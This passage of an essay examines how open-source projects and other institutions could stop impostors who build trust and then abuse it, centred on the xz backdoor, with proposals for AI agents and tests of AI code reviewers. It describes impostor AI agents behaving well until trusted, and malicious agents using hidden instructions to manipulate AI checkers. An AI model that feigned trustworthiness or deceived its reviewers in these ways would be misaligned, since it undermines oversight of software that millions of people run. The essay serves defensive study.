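Debian made reproducible builds a requirement in May 2026. Its migration software now stops a new package from entering the testing branch, where Debian prepares its next release, if nobody can reproduce it, according to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026). The software also blocks updates that make a previously reproducible package unreproducible. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* dates the rule from 9 May.

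This rule alone wouldn't have stopped the xz backdoor, because anyone who rebuilt the program from Jia Tan's archive would have got the same backdoored file. The check has to start from the public repository, and many packages aren't built from it. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server software depends on. Only ten used the archive that the hosting platform generates automatically from the repository, and the researchers couldn't establish where the code for nine came from.

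Comparing the two archives directly doesn't work well either, because honest maintainers often add useful files to theirs, such as ready-made manuals. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building the program from both archives and comparing the results. Harmless additions don't change the finished program, but a backdoor should.

Malka tried this on NixOS, a Linux distribution that had shipped the bad version. At first the two programs were identical, because the backdoor was designed to stay inactive on systems like NixOS. When Malka changed a setting to activate it, the programs differed. The method therefore detects the backdoor only where it is active, so a distribution that the attacker had targeted would need to run the check. The method also requires the package to be reproducible, which XZ Utils was in all 17 versions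 of the NixOS package collection that Malka sampled from 2017 to 2023.

Signed provenance is a signed record of the source and process that produced a file. A signature alone would have helped little, since Jia Tan had the authority to sign the bad releases and did. Lins and colleagues propose publishing each record in a permanent public log with a reference to the exact version of the source. Anyone could then rebuild the program from that version and discover any mismatch with the release. Users could also see if someone had published a release with a stolen key.

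These checks can't detect malicious code in the public source, because the program will still match that source. But they force an attacker to put all of the code where reviewers can see it.

A project can also restrict what each piece of software may do. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) shows that separating the stages of a build, so that test files can't affect the finished program, would have kept the backdoor out of the XZ Utils library. Lins and colleagues suggest running such libraries in sandboxes, which limit what a program can access, as web browsers already do with some of their components. The main obstacle is the work of adapting each program.

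### Delay and reversal

An institution can also wait between approving something and letting it take effect. Debian partly does this by keeping new versions in development branches before they reach a stable release. That delay, and Andres Freund's investigation of slow logins, kept the xz backdoor off most of the machines it might have reached.

The right length for a delay is hard to determine. Freund reported the backdoor 33 days after the first bad release, so a 30-day wait would have ended too early. The malicious event-stream component appeared on 5 October 2018 and nobody reported it until November, so a three-week wait would not have helped. If a bad release has a 3% chance of being discovered each day, a two-week delay would catch 35% of bad releases and a 30-day delay would catch 60%. But that chance depends on some people using the new version during the delay, as Freund was.

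Delays also hold back genuine security fixes, leaving users exposed to flaws that attackers may already know about. A faster route for urgent fixes would solve this, but impostors would try to use it, much as Hans Jansen pressed Debian to update XZ Utils. Someone other than the person who wrote a fix should therefore decide whether it is urgent.

The next defence is to reverse harmful changes. This works well on Wikipedia but is harder with software. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* reports that some distributions had trouble returning to an older version of XZ Utils. Their package systems treat the highest version number as the newest, so they had to give the old version a higher number than the bad one. GitHub also disabled the project's repository for several days, which made it harder for the public to investigate.

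Reversing an action also doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime. Removing a malicious package doesn't return stolen Bitcoin, and retracting a paper doesn't correct the treatment of patients whose doctors relied on it. An institution should use delays mainly for actions whose effects it can't undo.

### Standing that is specific and temporary

An institution can also limit trust to the kind of work that earned it, as *AgentReputation* proposes. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. Another has completed only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 expert-reviewed security audits. A client who needs an audit of software that controls $10 million would see only the audit records and choose the second agent.

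This would help most against people who build a record with easy work. A market that kept separate ratings for phone cases and laptops would show that the seller in the earlier example had never sold a laptop. The market could also limit the total value of a seller's undelivered orders. If the limit were $90, the fraud would bring in less than the $100 that the record cost. Honest sellers who wanted to move on to laptops would need another way to do so, such as escrow.

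Specific standing would have been less useful against Jia Tan, whose record was in exactly the job they abused.

Standing can also decay, and *AgentReputation* would give recent work more weight. If each contribution's weight halved every six months, an account that had been idle for two years would keep a sixteenth of its standing. The Lourdes account, which its owner hardly used between 2020 and 2022, might have lost its administrator powers this way. Decay also makes old accounts less valuable to thieves. But it wouldn't hinder an operator whose agents contribute every week, and an honest volunteer who took two years off to care for a child would almost have to start over.

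Letting publishing rights expire can make an attack worse. A rule that automatically removed inactive publishers would have left Tarr unable to withdraw the malicious version of event-stream, just as giving up his access did. A system could avoid this by letting former maintainers stop a release after they lose the right to publish.

### Scrutiny that rises with the stakes

Institutions usually check people less as they become more senior. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar system for AI agents, called graduated authority. Agents with little trust face limits on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight, while those with high reputations work with minimal intervention. An impostor that behaved well for long enough to earn a high reputation would get the same freedom as an honest agent.

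Their suggestion for high-stakes work is more promising. An agent would receive access only for the duration of a single task, and sometimes only after a human agrees, rather than holding permanent permission. Jia Tan would then have had to ask before publishing each release. Collin might well have approved version 5.6.0 after so many ordinary releases, but the request would at least have given him a reason to look. Tomašev and colleagues would also revoke access automatically when an agent's reputation drops suddenly or software detects suspicious behaviour. This could stop an attack early, though a rival could try to get an agent's access revoked by making false complaints.

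Both *AgentReputation* and graduated authority are proposals. Random assignment, which *AgentReputation* includes, has better support, mostly from the work on conference reviewing described earlier.

A rough calculation shows why even very trusted people should face checks. Suppose a check costs $50 of somebody's time and catches half of all malicious changes. The check is worthwhile if the chance that a change is malicious, multiplied by the damage it could do, is more than $100. For a correction to a manual that could do at most $1,000 of damage, that chance must be above 10%, so the project can skip the check for almost anyone. For code that could do $100 million of damage, the chance only has to be above one in a million, and few maintainers have earned enough trust for a project to assume their risk is lower than that.

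In 2023, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-testing service, to stop testing XZ Utils with a certain feature switched on. That feature later turned out to be essential to the backdoor. Lins and colleagues report that a program labelled the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan was one of the project's official contacts and had contributed to it before. Someone at OSS-Fuzz then quickly approved the request. OSS-Fuzz lets developers decide what it tests, which is reasonable when they are honest. But a request to switch off a safety check could do more harm than most changes, so a good record should count for less in approving one.

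### AI reviewers

AI could do some of the reviewing that volunteers don't have time for. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) planted 208 security holes in copies of ten real projects and tested six combinations of reviewing tool and language model. When all the malicious code arrived in a single pull request, the AI reviewers caught 42% to 79% of the attacks. Splitting an attack across several pull requests didn't make it harder to detect, and in most cases the detection rate rose slightly, perhaps because the reviewer had more than one chance to catch it.

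Three tools running the same small model caught 50–60% of the attacks when they read each pull request separately among 24 harmless ones, but only 16–22% when they read everything as one batch. A project that has an AI reviewer check a whole release at once to save money may therefore get much less protection.

Sometimes the reviewer noticed the dangerous change but misjudged it. In one case it described the malicious changes correctly but mistook them for a deliberate compromise between security and convenience. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, particularly if the author had a good reputation.

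The best of the six combinations used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much stronger models were available by December 2026 and would probably catch more, although attackers can use them too. Even a 79% detection rate is poor protection if a project treats every flagged change as an honest mistake and lets its author try again. Over three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.79³, or about 51%.

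Other automated checks can help. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) built a tool called Lily that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs for ten minutes. It raises an alarm if the program does something that its previous version didn't do and that is unusual for the new version. Lily detected backdoors in 90% of runs on individual changes and 83% of runs on full releases. On harmless code, it raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on individual changes and 4.3% of runs on full releases.

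According to Kokkonis and colleagues, Lily would have prevented three past attacks, on the file-transfer programs ProFTPD and vsFTPd and the programming language PHP. They don't include the xz backdoor among these. Their tests reached only about a third of the relevant code on average, mostly because the projects' own testing setups were incomplete. They point out that core maintainers in many projects can skip automatic checks, so they recommend that the hosting platform run Lily where the project's members can't switch it off.

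Someone still has to check the alarms. *MalTotal* (2026) used a language model to search about 120,000 repositories for malicious code and flagged 1,553. People reviewed these by hand and found 564 previously unknown malicious repositories, but also 502 false alarms. By *MalTotal*'s figures, having a model read all 118,200 source files in 2,168 projects would cost about $86, or 4 cents a project. But checking 1,553 alarms by hand would take nearly 780 hours at half an hour each.

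A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft had the same difficulty with accidental security flaws. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that it reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*, adds that seven researchers did the checking, which took about two days a project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws. One maintainer said it normally takes 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. Without paid staff to filter its findings, an AI reviewer could leave volunteers with more work.

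Letting an AI reviewer approve changes alone would also be risky. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious agent may try to manipulate AI checkers with hidden instructions, and that relying on a few models creates a single point of failure. If thousands of projects used the same reviewer, a change that deceived it once could get into all of them. An AI reviewer is safer as an extra check that can hold a change until a person looks at it but can't replace the second approver.

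### The four institutions compared

The table rates each institution on five features that affect how attractive it is to an impostor. The ratings are judgements based on the cases described so far, and assume the operator has capable agents. High ratings are good for the institution, except for exposure, where they are bad.

| | Open source | Wikipedia | Peer review | Marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
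| **Cost of a record** | Low in neglected projects: Jia Tan needed only a few small public patches. Medium in busy ones, which promote few outsiders | Low for automatic rights, which need only time and edits. Medium for administrators, who face a vote | Medium: a reviewer needs publications, although impostors have borrowed other people's | Low: cheap sales or fake purchases can build a rating |
| **Exposure** | High: one release can reach millions of machines | Low for most editors. Medium for administrators, who can delete pages and block people | Low for a reviewer, who is one of several. High for an editor, who may decide hundreds of papers | Medium: a seller can take many orders before the first complaint |
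| **Visibility** | Medium: anyone can read the code, but release archives may contain something else | High: the history shows every edit and who made it | Low: most venues hide reviewers' names | Medium: ratings are public, but fake sales look like real ones |
| **Reversibility** | Low: withdrawing a release doesn't undo what it did on users' machines | High: editors can restore a page in moments, although slanted coverage may last longer | Low: journals are slow to retract papers, and most suspect ones remain | High where the platform holds the money or refunds buyers. Low elsewhere |
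| **Independence of approval** | Low in small projects, where one person may write and release the code. Medium where a second maintainer must agree | Medium: many people vote on administrators, but they mostly read the same record | Medium: several people review a paper, but one editor may choose them all | Low: each buyer judges alone, and a seller's accomplice can pose as a buyer |
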